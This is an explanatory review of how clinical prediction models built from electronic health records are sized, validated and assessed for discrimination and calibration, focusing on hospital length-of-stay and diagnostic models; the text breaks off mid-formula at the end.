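# Sample size and validation standards for clinical prediction models built from electronic health records

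## What is a clinical prediction model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability or value of a health outcome. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, give well-known examples. The Framingham risk score and QRISK2 estimate a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within 10 years, and the Wells score estimates the chance that a patient has a blood clot in the lung. Developers have traditionally used regression equations, and increasingly use machine learning methods such as random forests and neural networks. Many now take their data from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital records of diagnoses, tests, treatments and visits that hospitals and clinics keep for care and billing.

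Clinicians routinely use very few of the prediction models that developers publish. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, report more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease, more than 400 for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. The reasons they give for the low uptake include small samples and the lack of any fair test of accuracy.

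### The parts of a model

Two invented models illustrate the terms. The long-stay model runs when a patient enters hospital and estimates the probability that the stay will exceed seven days. It is prognostic, because the outcome lies in the future. The case-finding model searches the records of a large population for people with a particular undiagnosed disease, which 1 person in 200 has. This model is diagnostic, because the outcome already exists when it runs.

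A prognostic model needs a precise question. Yang, Kors and colleagues (2022) divide the question into four parts in *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development*: a target population at an index date, an outcome, a period in which the outcome can occur, and an earlier observation window that supplies the data. For the long-stay model, the population might be adults who arrive as emergencies, the index date the day of arrival, and the observation window the two years before that day.

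The items of data that enter the model are its predictors: age, say, or the number of admissions in the past year. In a logistic regression, the commonest form for a yes-or-no outcome, the model adds them up on the log-odds scale:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's risk, each x is a predictor value, and each b is a coefficient that the developers estimate from data. One predictor can need several coefficients. Age needs one if its effect is modelled as a straight line, while a ward type with four categories needs three. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack that has eight predictors but 10 coefficients, because one predictor, a graded scale of heart failure, needs three.

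A candidate predictor parameter is a coefficient that could enter the model, counted before the developers select predictors. If they consider 40 coefficients and keep 10, the count is 40.

An event is a patient in the dataset who has the outcome. If one admission in five lasts more than seven days, 10,000 admissions give the long-stay model 2,000 events. The same number of records gives the case-finding model only 50 events, so it would need 400,000 records to reach 2,000. The number of records in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it.

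### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Discrimination is how well a model assigns higher predicted risks to patients who have the outcome than to those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also called the c-statistic. For a model that predicts stays of more than seven days, the AUROC compares every patient who stayed that long with every patient who did not. It is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who stayed longer, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

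Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among 100 patients with a predicted 20% risk of staying more than seven days, about 20 should stay that long.

A model can do well on one property and badly on the other. Suppose the long-stay model sorts 1,000 new admissions into the right order but doubles everyone's risk:

| Patients | Stayed more than seven days | Observed frequency | Predicted risk |
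|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 80% |

The AUROC is 0.73, the same as if the model had predicted 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, because doubling the predictions leaves the order of patients unchanged. But the model predicts 260 long stays and only 130 occur, a ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) of 0.5. A hospital that assigned discharge planners to all patients with a predicted risk above 30% would assign them to 300 patients, although only 100 have an actual risk that high.

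*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. The version of the Framingham score adopted by NICE, England's guideline body, ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2, which was well calibrated.

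No single AUROC threshold marks a good model in every field. Riley and colleagues point out that 0.8 may be high in a field with strong predictors and 0.6 may be high where prediction is hard. Some researchers also call the AUROC misleading for rare outcomes. Suppose the case-finding model searches 100,000 records, 500 of them from people with the disease, using a cut-off that catches 80% of those people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 400 people who have the disease and 9,950 who do not, about 25 false alarms for each case found, and its AUROC can still be above 0.9. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject this criticism, arguing that the AUROC properly measures ranking whether the outcome is rare or common, and should not weigh false alarms against missed cases. They accept that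 it leaves much out and that no value of it shows a model to be useful, so a high AUROC does not prove that a search is worth running.

### Reading a calibration plot and a calibration slope

A calibration plot has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. The predicted risks are too high where the curve runs below the diagonal and too low where it runs above. The doubled model's curve lies below the diagonal throughout, with an observed frequency of 20% at a predicted risk of 40%.

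Real calibration curves usually depart from the diagonal in only one region. When Riley and colleagues tested the heart attack model on 38,642 patients, its predictions were accurate up to a risk of about 15% and too high beyond 20%. A plot of ten equal-sized groups of patients would have hidden most of this, since nine of the groups had predicted risks below 20%. Riley and colleagues therefore ask for a smooth curve fitted to all individual patients. They also thought the model might still be usable, because treatment decisions in this setting are made at risks of roughly 5% to 10%, where the curve was close to the diagonal.

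The calibration slope measures how well the spread of predictions fits new data. Researchers convert each predicted risk to log-odds and fit a logistic regression of the real outcomes on those log-odds; the coefficient is the slope. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Relative to the average, they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the development data, typically produces a slope below 1 in new patients.

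The doubled model has a slope of about 0.70. Doubling a risk of 5% raises the log-odds by 0.75, but doubling a risk of 40% raises them by 1.79, so the predictions are too widely spread as well as too high. If the model had doubled everyone's odds instead of their risk, the slope would have been 1 and the error would have shown up only in the average prediction.

The slope should therefore be reported with the O/E ratio. The heart attack model had an almost perfect O/E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. A model of breast cancer recurrence in the same article had a slope of 1.10, close to the ideal value of 1, but 27% more recurrences occurred than it predicted. Many developers publish neither figure. Yang and colleagues found that, for models built from EHR data between 2009 and 2019, more than 90% of internal validations reported an AUROC but fewer than 30% included a calibration plot.

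Some length-of-stay models predict a number of days rather than the probability of an event, so AUROC does not apply to them. Their developers report R² (the share of the variation in stays that the predictions explain) or the mean squared error. They can still check calibration by plotting actual against predicted stays.

### Development and validation

Every measure of a model's accuracy depends on the patients used to calculate it. During development, researchers choose the model's predictors and estimate its coefficients using data from one group of patients. Performance in those same patients, called apparent performance, overstates how well the model performs in new patients from the same population. The difference between the two is called optimism.

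Collins and colleagues used data on 20,207 patients from CRASH-2, a trial in trauma care, to show how large optimism can be. They drew samples of different sizes and fitted a model of death within 28 days to each, using four real predictors and 10 of random noise. In small samples the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while the model fitted to all the data had an AUROC of 0.815.

Internal validation estimates how well a model will perform in new patients from the population used to develop it. In bootstrapping, researchers draw patients at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. They repeat every step of model building on that sample, then compare the new model's performance there with its performance in the original data. The difference is one estimate of optimism. They do this about 500 times and subtract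 the average difference from the original model's apparent performance, which was measured in the data used to build it. In cross-validation, they divide the patients into five or 10 groups, build a model on all but one group, test it on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once.

The groups can also be hospitals or regions. This is called internal-external cross-validation, and it shows how much performance varies between places. The ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in adults with covid-19, was tested this way on 74,944 patients from nine UK regions. Its AUROC in the region left out ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77.

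External validation tests a finished model, with its coefficients unchanged, on data from other hospitals or places. Researchers disagree about whether testing on later patients from the same hospital also counts. Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2024 guidance, classify it as external, but Yang and colleagues classify it as internal, so readers need to check what a paper means by "external validation". Collins and colleagues object to calling a model "validated" because the word suggests that the model has met an agreed standard, when it only means that someone has tested it.

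### How record data differ from research data

EHRs are attractive because they are large. The QRISK2 study used data on more than 1.5 million patients from 355 general practices, with over 95,000 new cases of cardiovascular disease, whereas a single cohort study usually has a limited number of events.

In a cohort study, researchers decide what to measure, in whom and when, whereas electronic health records come from routine work. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists bedside care, national benchmarking and reimbursement among the purposes of these records, and notes that the tests in a record depend on the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures. Sicker patients therefore have fuller records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,000 patients who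 had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 (gravely ill) of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' physical status scale had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in class 1 (healthy). A researcher who includes only patients with complete data will therefore over-represent sick patients. A missing test is also informative, because it often means that no doctor saw a reason to order it.

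Diagnosis codes also cause problems. Coders usually assign them after discharge for reimbursement, and Albu and colleagues warn that codes can overstate or understate illness, or record a condition that doctors considered and then ruled out. The problem is more serious for the case-finding model, because people with the undiagnosed disease have no code for it. They appear healthy in the dataset, so the model learns what diagnosed patients look like.

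Codes entered late can also reveal the outcome that a model is meant to predict. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built models of death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.976. Its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest and brain death, which nobody could have entered in time for a useful prediction. Of 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within the same admission, 37 used such codes. The long-stay model would have the same problem if its predictors included a code for an infection that the patient caught in the second week.

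The equivalent risk for a case-finding model comes from tests and codes that doctors enter while already investigating the disease. A Brazilian study of heart failure, *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, guarded against this by discarding all data from the 12 months before each patient's diagnosis. It also used nearly equal numbers of people with and without heart failure. A model fitted to such a sample starts from a prevalence of about 50%, so its predicted risks would need rescaling before they could be applied to the general population.

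### Three separate questions

Claims about a model often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the dataset was large enough, whether the model works elsewhere, and whether using it helps patients.

Whether the dataset was large enough depends mainly on the number of events and the number of candidate predictor parameters. Even a large enough dataset can produce a poor model if the data are bad. The MIMIC models of death in hospital were developed from data that included 8,417 deaths, but they would have been useless at the bedside.

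Only data from a new setting can show whether a model works there. Researchers developed a version of the Wells score for blood clots in the leg using hospital outpatients, and 3% of those it classed as low-risk had a clot. As Riley and colleagues recount in their 2016 article, the figure in primary care was 12%, too high for doctors to rule out a clot based on the score.

Whether using a model helps patients depends on what clinicians do with its predictions. Net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at a chosen risk threshold, gives a theoretical estimate, but the best evidence is a randomised trial comparing care with and without the model. Accuracy measured after adoption is a poor substitute for a trial. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues found that models can keep good discrimination or calibration in use and still harm patients through self-fulfilling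 prophecies. If staff put off discharge planning for every patient the long-stay model flags, those patients will stay longer and the model will look accurate.

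## How large are the datasets behind hospital length-of-stay tools, and how well have the tools been tested?

Hospitals predict length of stay to plan beds, staff and operations. The models are built on datasets of very different sizes. *Predicting hospital length of stay using machine learning* describes a joint replacement model for rural hospitals in Montana that was trained on 127 patients and tested on 31. The article also describes a model built on 2.3 million patients from all the hospitals in New York state.

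Systematic reviews show where other studies fall between these extremes. *Hospital length of stay prediction tools for all hospital admissions* (Gokhale, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers 25 studies of all admissions and 14 of general medicine, which treats adults with a broad mix of non-surgical illnesses. Its companion review, *Hospital length of stay prediction for general surgery and total knee arthroplasty* (2023), covers five studies of general surgery and 10 of knee replacement. Two reviews from 2026 add newer work on machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients* (Blum, Glynatsis and colleagues) covers nine eligible studies, and *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction* (Zepeda-Lugo, Insfran-Rivarola and colleagues) covers 33 for intensive care.

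In the table, a record is a patient or an admission, and a dash means the review gives no figure. The last column uses PROBAST, a checklist for judging a study's risk of bias, or its 2025 update for artificial intelligence.

| Review and patients | Studies | Records per study, median (range) | Predictors, median (range) | Handling of missing data | No calibration reported | Externally tested | High risk of bias |
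|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gokhale and colleagues, all admissions | 25 | 53,211 (332–42,896,026) | 18 (2–714) | Under-reported in 84% of studies | 80% of models | 2 studies | 68% of studies (analysis only) |
| Gokhale and colleagues, general medicine | 14 | 19,095 (33–2,997,249) | 12 (5–1,001) | A weakness in 85% of studies | 78% of studies | None | 14 of 14 |
| Gokhale and colleagues, general surgery | 5 | 1,165 (300–35,179,507) | 12 (7–1,094) | Unreported for 7 of 15 models; incomplete records excluded for 8 | 10 or 11 of 15 models | 2 studies | 2 of 5 |
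| Gokhale and colleagues, knee replacement | 10 | 4,467 (155–171,025) | 9 (2–20) | Poorly reported in 6 of 10 studies | – | 1 study | 9 of 10 |
| Blum and colleagues, general surgery | 9 | 2,352 (83–42,751) | – | – | – | 1 study | 4 of 9 |
| Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues, intensive care | 33 | – (48–216,280) | – | Often under-reported | 30 of 33 studies | 3 studies | 25 of 33 |

Some of the largest datasets count admissions rather than patients, so a patient admitted three times appears three times. The medians can also mislead, since the one for general surgery comes from only five studies, whose datasets range from 300 patients to 35 million.

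If one admission in five is a long stay, the median all-admission study contains about 10,600 events and the median general surgery study about 230. Whether these numbers are large enough depends on how many candidate predictor parameters the developers considered, but the reviews report median numbers of predictors, not parameters.

### How developers tested their models

Older studies often lacked testing. *Hospital Length of Stay Prediction Methods*, a review by Lequertier and colleagues, covers 74 studies from a search spanning 1972 to September 2019. In 26 of them (35%), researchers used no test set, so their figures describe apparent performance. In another 35 they used a separate test set, and in 13 they used cross-validation. Both methods became more common over the last decade of that period.

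Stone, Zwiggelaar and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the prediction of hospital length of stay*, discussed 93 studies and concluded that many models cannot be used outside the hospital where they were developed, because developers tune them and prepare the data in such specific ways. This is a judgement from reading the studies, not a count of failed tests. The review was a rapid evidence assessment, a shortened form of systematic review, and had no protocol.

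Researchers study emergency department stays separately, measuring them from registration to discharge or transfer. Farimani, Karim and colleagues (2024), in *Models to predict length of stay in the emergency department*, found 34 studies. Researchers developed new models in 29 and tested existing tools in five, including two triage scales. Farimani and colleagues rated the development studies poor to fair on several points, such as sample size, choice of predictors, treatment of missing data and reproducibility.

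External validation is rare in every group in the table, and the counts need checking because the reviews sometimes count papers, sometimes models and sometimes validations. For all admissions, the review reports four externally validated models from two studies, and its list of models matches, with two from each paper. For general surgery, the review refers at one point to "three externally validated studies", but its list of models shows three validations from two papers, all of one tool, the Risk Stratification Index. Two of the three validations used the same 101,202 patients, once with the index alone and once with age, sex and race added, so the index was tested in only two groups of patients.

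The only externally tested model in the review by Blum and colleagues performed much worse in new patients. It predicted whether patients would stay longer than the median after keyhole removal of the right side of the colon. The random forest version's AUROC fell from 0.92 in the development data to 0.65 in the validation data, and the support vector machine version's fell from 0.86 to 0.75. In the development data, 93.5% of patients were recorded as having a blood transfusion during surgery, compared with 3.55% in the validation data. Blum and colleagues suspect that the developers had reversed the coding.

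Developers paid little attention to missing data and calibration. For eight of the 15 general surgery models, they dropped every patient with an incomplete record, and for the other seven they did not report how they handled missing data.

Calibration matters to a hospital that adds up predicted risks to forecast how many beds it will need. Gokhale and colleagues found calibration results for only a fifth of the all-admission models, and judged those models well enough calibrated. Their surgical review gives the number of general surgery models with calibration results as four in one place and five in another. It also describes these models as sufficiently calibrated, but later reports that the externally validated ones were poorly calibrated. The validation papers contained calibration plots but no slopes or intercepts, so readers can't determine from the published figures which description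 is correct.

### What the pooled results mean

A meta-analysis combines results from several studies into one estimate. Gokhale and colleagues report 95% prediction intervals, the range in which the AUROC should fall in a new population. A confidence interval is narrower because it describes only the uncertainty in the average AUROC.

For all admissions, the prediction interval for the AUROC runs from 0.596 to 0.798. It is based on four AUROCs (0.676, 0.677, 0.705 and 0.723), all from scores that measure frailty using administrative data. The interval is far wider than the spread of these values because four results are too few to estimate reliably how much performance varies. The standard formula therefore multiplies the estimated spread by about 4.3 for four results, compared with about 2 for many.

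The interval applies only to frailty scores, not to the other models in the review, which included gradient boosting and neural networks. Even the four pooled results cover different outcomes, with two concerning stays of more than 10 days and two concerning the longest quarter of stays in each country. Gokhale and colleagues also report no publication bias, citing a p-value below 0.001 from Egger's test, which checks for missing small studies. A value that low would normally suggest bias, but four results are too few for the test to be informative either way.

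One of the pooled scores, the Hospital Frailty Risk Score, has since had a similar result in a different population. *External validation of the hospital frailty risk score among older adults* reports a c-statistic of 0.694 for prolonged stays among ventilated patients aged 75 or over. That figure comes from a new regression that also adjusted for patient and hospital characteristics, so it does not show how the score would perform alone.

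The surgical interval, from 0.803 to 0.970, looks much better. Gokhale and colleagues call it excellent but warn that there are few studies. It comes from the three validations of the Risk Stratification Index, with AUROCs of 0.884, 0.886 and 0.887. With only three results, the multiplier in the formula rises to about 12.7, which again makes the interval wide. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, but two of them share the same patients.

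A more serious problem is that the index uses diagnosis and procedure codes, which usually come after discharge and can record complications that arose during the stay, as in the MIMIC models of death in hospital. Patients in the validation studies had on average about seven diagnosis codes and three procedure codes. Gokhale and colleagues note that all the general surgery studies predicted the stay after discharge, although three had some capacity to make predictions at admission. An AUROC of 0.88 therefore measures how well a completed record accounts for a stay that has ended. That can help an analyst compare hospitals with different patients, but it is not evidence that the index would work on the day of arrival. A version using only the planned operation and diagnoses from earlier admissions would need its own validation.

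For intensive care, Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues pooled 10 of 33 studies and obtained an AUROC of 0.90 (confidence interval 0.889 to 0.912). The other 23 studies did not report enough information for pooling. The pooling used the best-performing model from each study, which raises the average because the best of several models in one dataset leads partly by chance. Researchers had tested only three of the 33 models on independent data from elsewhere, yet the review's opening summary refers to "robust generalizability". Later in the article, Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues treat the pooled figure as an upper bound because most of the studies had a high risk of bias.

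### Predictors that do not exist yet

The long-stay model from the previous section runs at admission, so it can use only data available by then. Many published models do not meet this condition. According to Gokhale and colleagues, only a third of the 74 studies in the earlier review by Lequertier and colleagues made the prediction at or before admission. In Gokhale and colleagues' own all-admission review, 84% of studies used data collected at and during admission, and the rest also used data from after discharge. Their list of common predictors includes the date and time of discharge, which give the length of stay when combined with the time of admission.

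Less obvious cases involve predictors that accumulate during the stay, such as the number of tests, consultations or drugs, which several developers used. Someone who has been in hospital for 10 days has usually had more tests than someone who arrived yesterday, so the count partly measures the time already spent there. Such a count is acceptable if the model runs on a fixed day, uses only data recorded by then and predicts the remaining stay. If the developers count tests over the whole admission, the model uses information that isn't available when the prediction is needed.

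Blum and colleagues found clear examples in surgery:

- A model of stays after gallbladder removal included the number of days in hospital before the operation, which is part of the total stay that it was predicting.
- A model for pelvic cancer surgery included readmission within 30 days, which nobody can know until after discharge.
- A model for colorectal cancer used the distance that patients could walk three days after surgery. It had an AUROC of 0.99, but the dataset contained only 83 patients, so overfitting is a likely explanation as well.

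Five of the nine studies reported which predictors mattered most, and in four of those five, at least one important predictor would have been unavailable when needed. Among the studies that Blum and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches to Predict Postoperative Length of Hospital Stay*, a review of five studies with 5,009 head and neck cancer patients, found a similar range of 0.66 to 0.80. Both ranges are more believable for surgical models than an AUROC of 0.99.

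The same timing question applies to the frailty scores. Street, Maynou and colleagues (2021), in *The use of linked routine data to optimise calculation*, note that researchers have applied the Hospital Frailty Risk Score inconsistently, particularly in how they use diagnoses from previous admissions. A hospital could calculate the score on arrival from earlier admissions alone. If the score also needs the codes for the current admission, it is incomplete until the patient has been discharged.

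Future information can also enter through the rules for choosing patients. One team whose model predicts readiness for discharge excluded anyone readmitted within 30 days. A ward using the model could not exclude these patients, because it would not yet know who they were. Blum and colleagues point out that they are probably the patients whose readiness is hardest to predict.

### What counts as a long stay?

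Researchers do not agree on the definition of a prolonged stay. In general medicine, the cut-offs ranged from three to 30 days. For all admissions, Gokhale and colleagues give a range of five to 14 days, but their list of models also includes stays of under one day, under two days and over 30 days. Knee replacement studies used cut-offs of one to five days, and intensive care studies used cut-offs from more than 48 hours to at least 14 days.

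Other definitions depend on the patients in the study. Several surgical teams used the median stay as the cutoff, so about half of their patients had a prolonged stay whatever the hospital's usual practice. A South Korean team studying cancer patients defined prolonged stays as the longest ones that together made up half of all bed days. This definition identifies the patients who use the most resources, but the cutoff in days varies by cancer type.

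An eight-day stay is therefore long in one study and short in another, and two models with the same AUROC may be predicting quite different things. Identifying patients who will go home tomorrow depends largely on what treatment they came for, while identifying those who will still be in hospital in a month may depend more on complications and on whether they have somewhere to go after discharge.

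The cut-off also changes the number of events, which can make measures such as accuracy misleading. One random forest in the all-admission review predicted stays of more than 30 days with 97.3% accuracy. If 3% of patients stay that long, a rule that predicts a short stay for everyone is 97% accurate but identifies none of the long-stay patients.

Predicting the number of days avoids a cut-off, but the results have been poor. Blum and colleagues found root mean squared errors of 4.6 to 12.7 days in the studies with less risk of bias. This measure gives extra weight to large errors. The best of these models, for elective surgery, had an average error of 1.9 days, so much of its root mean squared error of 4.6 days came from a minority of patients with badly wrong predictions. In intensive care, Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues cite a model that explained less than 4% of the variation in length of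 stay.

A third approach is to predict each day whether the patient will leave soon. An Australian model of discharge within the next 12 hours had an AUROC of 0.85 in its validation data but identified only 56% of the patients who left in that time. The short horizon makes the task easier but gives bed managers at most 12 hours' notice. None of the nine teams in Blum and colleagues' review compared their model with the estimates that ward staff already make, so it is unclear whether any of these predictions would improve on current practice.

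### Two of the largest models

The 42.9 million admissions at the top of the range come from 973 US hospitals. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) used them to build separate models of death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. About 8.9 million of the admissions lasted more than seven days. The models used basic details such as age, insurance and type of admission, plus the billing charges from the first calendar day, but no laboratory results or vital signs.

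The AUROC for a long stay was 0.82. The original article also reports an AUROC of 0.71 for predicting readmission within 30 days. Gokhale and colleagues list 0.82 as the development result and appear to have misread 0.71 as the result of a temporal validation, which would suggest a large loss of accuracy in later patients. Because the two figures are for different outcomes, comparing them does not show whether the length-of-stay model became less accurate over time.

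The 0.82 comes from a random sample of admissions set aside for testing, so it does not show how the model would perform in a hospital outside the 973. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also did not link admissions from the same patient, so one person's admissions could appear in both the training and the test data. They left out patients who died within seven days, although a hospital could not know on the first day who those patients would be.

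More records did not make up for less detailed data. An earlier model, built on the full records of 216,221 patients and tuned separately for two hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.86 for the same outcome. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues were more interested in how close the two figures are than in the gap. They argue that much of a model's apparent skill may come from data that reflect clinicians' actions. For example, a charge for an urgent heart test shows that a doctor was worried, even if the model's data don't include the result. They therefore argue that a model meant to guide individual decisions should have to outperform clinicians. They see fewer objections to using such models for staffing and bed planning, where it does not matter if a prediction repeats what the doctor already suspects.

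*Hospital Length of Stay Prediction for Planned Admissions* (2024) describes six types of model built from 129,938 admissions at Seoul National University Bundang Hospital in South Korea. Stays of seven days or more made up 27% of these admissions. The researchers then tested the models on 169,165 admissions at a second hospital, Seoul National University Hospital.

The abstract gives an AUROC of 0.891 for the first hospital, Bundang, and 0.804 for the second, but these figures are for different models. Extreme gradient boosting was the best model at Bundang, with 0.891, and fell to 0.774 at the second hospital. Random forest fell from 0.881 to 0.804, and logistic regression from 0.853 to 0.760. A team choosing a model from the Bundang results alone would have picked extreme gradient boosting, which ranked fourth of the six models at the second hospital and identified 47% of the long stays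 there, compared with 69% at Bundang.

This was a fairly easy test. The two hospitals share an electronic record system, and both had converted their data to the same standard format. The proportion of long stays was almost the same, at 28% in the second hospital, although only 31% of patients there had an operation, compared with 54% at Bundang. The study also included only patients who survived and stayed between two and 30 days, so the models were not tested on the longest stays or on patients who died, although ordinary use would include both.

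The researchers reported good calibration at both hospitals, based on calibration plots and Brier scores, which average the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. Predicting the exact day was much harder. Their best model for this task, light gradient boosting, had an AUROC of 0.75 for identifying five-day stays at Bundang but 0.595 at the second hospital, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

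## How large are the electronic-record datasets behind diagnosis and other outcome models?

Researchers also use electronic records to predict death, readmission, delirium, falls and many individual diseases. The broadest reviews of these models report median dataset sizes of roughly 7,000 to 30,000 patients. Far fewer patients had the outcome, and some reviews don't report how many.

### Reviews covering many outcomes

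A systematic review of 107 studies published from 2009 to 2014 found a median sample size of 26,100. The studies predicted outcomes such as death, hospital admission and use of services, using a median of 27 predictors. Researchers tested a model across sites in 26 of the studies.

Yang and colleagues covered a longer period and counted models instead of studies. They found 579 prognostic models, 135 from 2009–2014 and 444 from 2015–2019. Between the two periods, the median number of patients rose from 7,086 to 15,865, events from 536 to 857, and candidate predictors from 21 to 46. The share of models externally validated on another database in the paper that presented them hardly changed, from 10% to 12%. Developers tested only six of these 69 externally validated models on data from another country.

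Dataset sizes varied widely around these medians. In the later period, a quarter of the models used data from fewer than about 1,800 patients, and another quarter used data from more than 68,000. The bottom quarter had 199 events or fewer in both periods, even though the median dataset grew.

For 2009–2014, the two reviews cover almost the same number of studies (107 and 101), yet one median sample size is nearly four times the other. Differences in how the reviews selected studies could explain much of the gap. Yang and colleagues searched more databases, left out papers mainly about a new method, and included only models that predict a future outcome. A median sample size therefore describes the studies a particular search found, not record-based prediction in general.

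Swinckels, Bennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Deep Learning and Machine Learning*, accepted only studies with more than 1,000 participants, so the sizes of their 20 early-detection studies are not typical of the field. Two of the 20 used an external validation dataset. Pollington, Denaxas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment*, set no such minimum and found 62 studies that used the order of events in a patient's record to study or predict disease. Thirteen of the 62 had fewer than 10,000 people, and 10 had more than a million.

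### Does a larger dataset go with a higher AUROC?

Developers usually expect deep learning models, which are neural networks with several layers, to need a lot of data. Hama, Alsaleh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes*, reviewed 84 studies that trained such models on patients' diagnosis codes in the order they appeared. The studies' 125 training datasets had a median of 29,256 patients and ranged from 1,095 to 5.2 million.

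Seven of the 84 studies checked whether the model generalised. Four tested it in another place or institution, three in different demographic groups and two in a different period; some did more than one. Hama and colleagues rated 59 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of the imbalance between the numbers of patients with and without the outcome.

They also found that models trained on more patients tended to have a higher AUROC (P = 0.02), and wrote that sample size has a "notable impact" on it. The comparison cannot show such an impact, because each dataset came from a different study with its own outcome, patients and method, and nobody measured how AUROC changed when a dataset was enlarged.

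Outcomes differ in how easy they are to predict. In the review of 107 studies, the average AUROC was 0.84 for death and 0.71 for hospital admission. If teams with large databases predict death more often than teams with small ones, larger databases will tend to have higher AUROCs even if the extra patients do not improve the predictions. In an example from Hama and colleagues, one model was good at predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, many of which were already in the record. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell by about half when it had to predict a disease that was new to the patient.

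The mix of patients also affects AUROC. In a whole-population register, a model can use age alone to rank most 80-year-olds above most 20-year-olds for risk of heart failure. Ranking is harder in an intensive care unit, where nearly everyone is seriously ill. Because population registers tend to be larger than intensive care databases, this difference would again produce an association between dataset size and AUROC.

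Methods changed as datasets grew. From 2019, more teams used transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, so a recent study may have both more patients and a better model. The association also covers only the 41 of 84 studies that reported their best result as an AUROC.

A fair test would be to train the same model on increasingly large shares of one dataset and measure each version's performance on the same held-out patients. Such experiments produce learning curves, which a later section covers.

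### Many studies, few databases

Many of the 125 datasets share a source, so they do not represent 125 separate groups of patients. MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive care admissions, supplied 31. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds British general practice records, supplied 11, Cerner Health Facts eight, Sutter Health five and MIMIC-IV three. These five sources account for 58 datasets, so the 125 come from at most 72 distinct sources.

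Reusing a database lets researchers compare methods on the same patients, and lets teams without access to hospital records do useful work. But 31 good results on MIMIC-III are not 31 independent confirmations that a method works, because every model trained on the database can learn any unusual coding practices in it. The P value for the relationship between sample size and AUROC has the same weakness if it was calculated as though the datasets were independent.

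Intensive care patients are also unrepresentative of patients elsewhere. Hama and colleagues point out that intensive care patients are sicker than a general hospital population and have short intervals between their diagnosis codes. Readers often cannot tell whether a dataset has this problem, because 52 of 92 datasets had no clearly reported clinical setting.

### Diagnosis in primary care

General practitioners see patients early, when symptoms are vague, so a model that picks out a likely disease could be useful to them. *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care* (Hunik, 2025) found 15 studies that used machine learning on primary care records for this purpose. Nine had a high risk of bias, and the risk was unclear in the other six. Four of the 15 assessed calibration, and two tested a model externally in primary care.

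Some of the models were of little use to a GP, even if their performance figures were good. One predicted diabetes from measurements that included fasting glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, and another predicted hypertension from blood pressure.

Five of the 15 studies had too few patients with the outcome. Four of the five were small. One used 800 clinical notes to distinguish between headache diagnoses, and another had 133 cases of sight-threatening eye disease among 2,942 patients. The fifth had too few patients with the outcome even though it used a database of 930,590 people.

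Primary Sjögren's syndrome is an autoimmune disease that mainly affects the glands producing tears and saliva. Dros, Bos and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of primary Sjögren’s syndrome in primary care*, linked Dutch GP records to hospital claims and looked for people who received their first hospital diagnosis of the disease in 2017. They found 1,411, or about 1.5 in every 1,000 people.

Dros and colleagues trained on three quarters of the data, which included about 1,058 of the 1,411 cases, and kept the rest for choosing a cut-off and for testing. They paired the training cases with an equal number of randomly chosen people without the disease, so they trained the model on about 2,100 people, or 0.2% of the database. Hunik's summary instead lists all 1,411 as training cases.

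The team started with 963 possible predictors, or about 1.1 training cases per predictor. After they removed predictors that were rarely present, 182 remained, or about 5.8 cases per predictor. The figure of 930,590 alone does not show how few cases there were for each predictor.

### Why events matter more than records

For a yes-or-no predictor with a weak effect, the variance of the estimated coefficient is roughly proportional to

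1/cases + 1/controls

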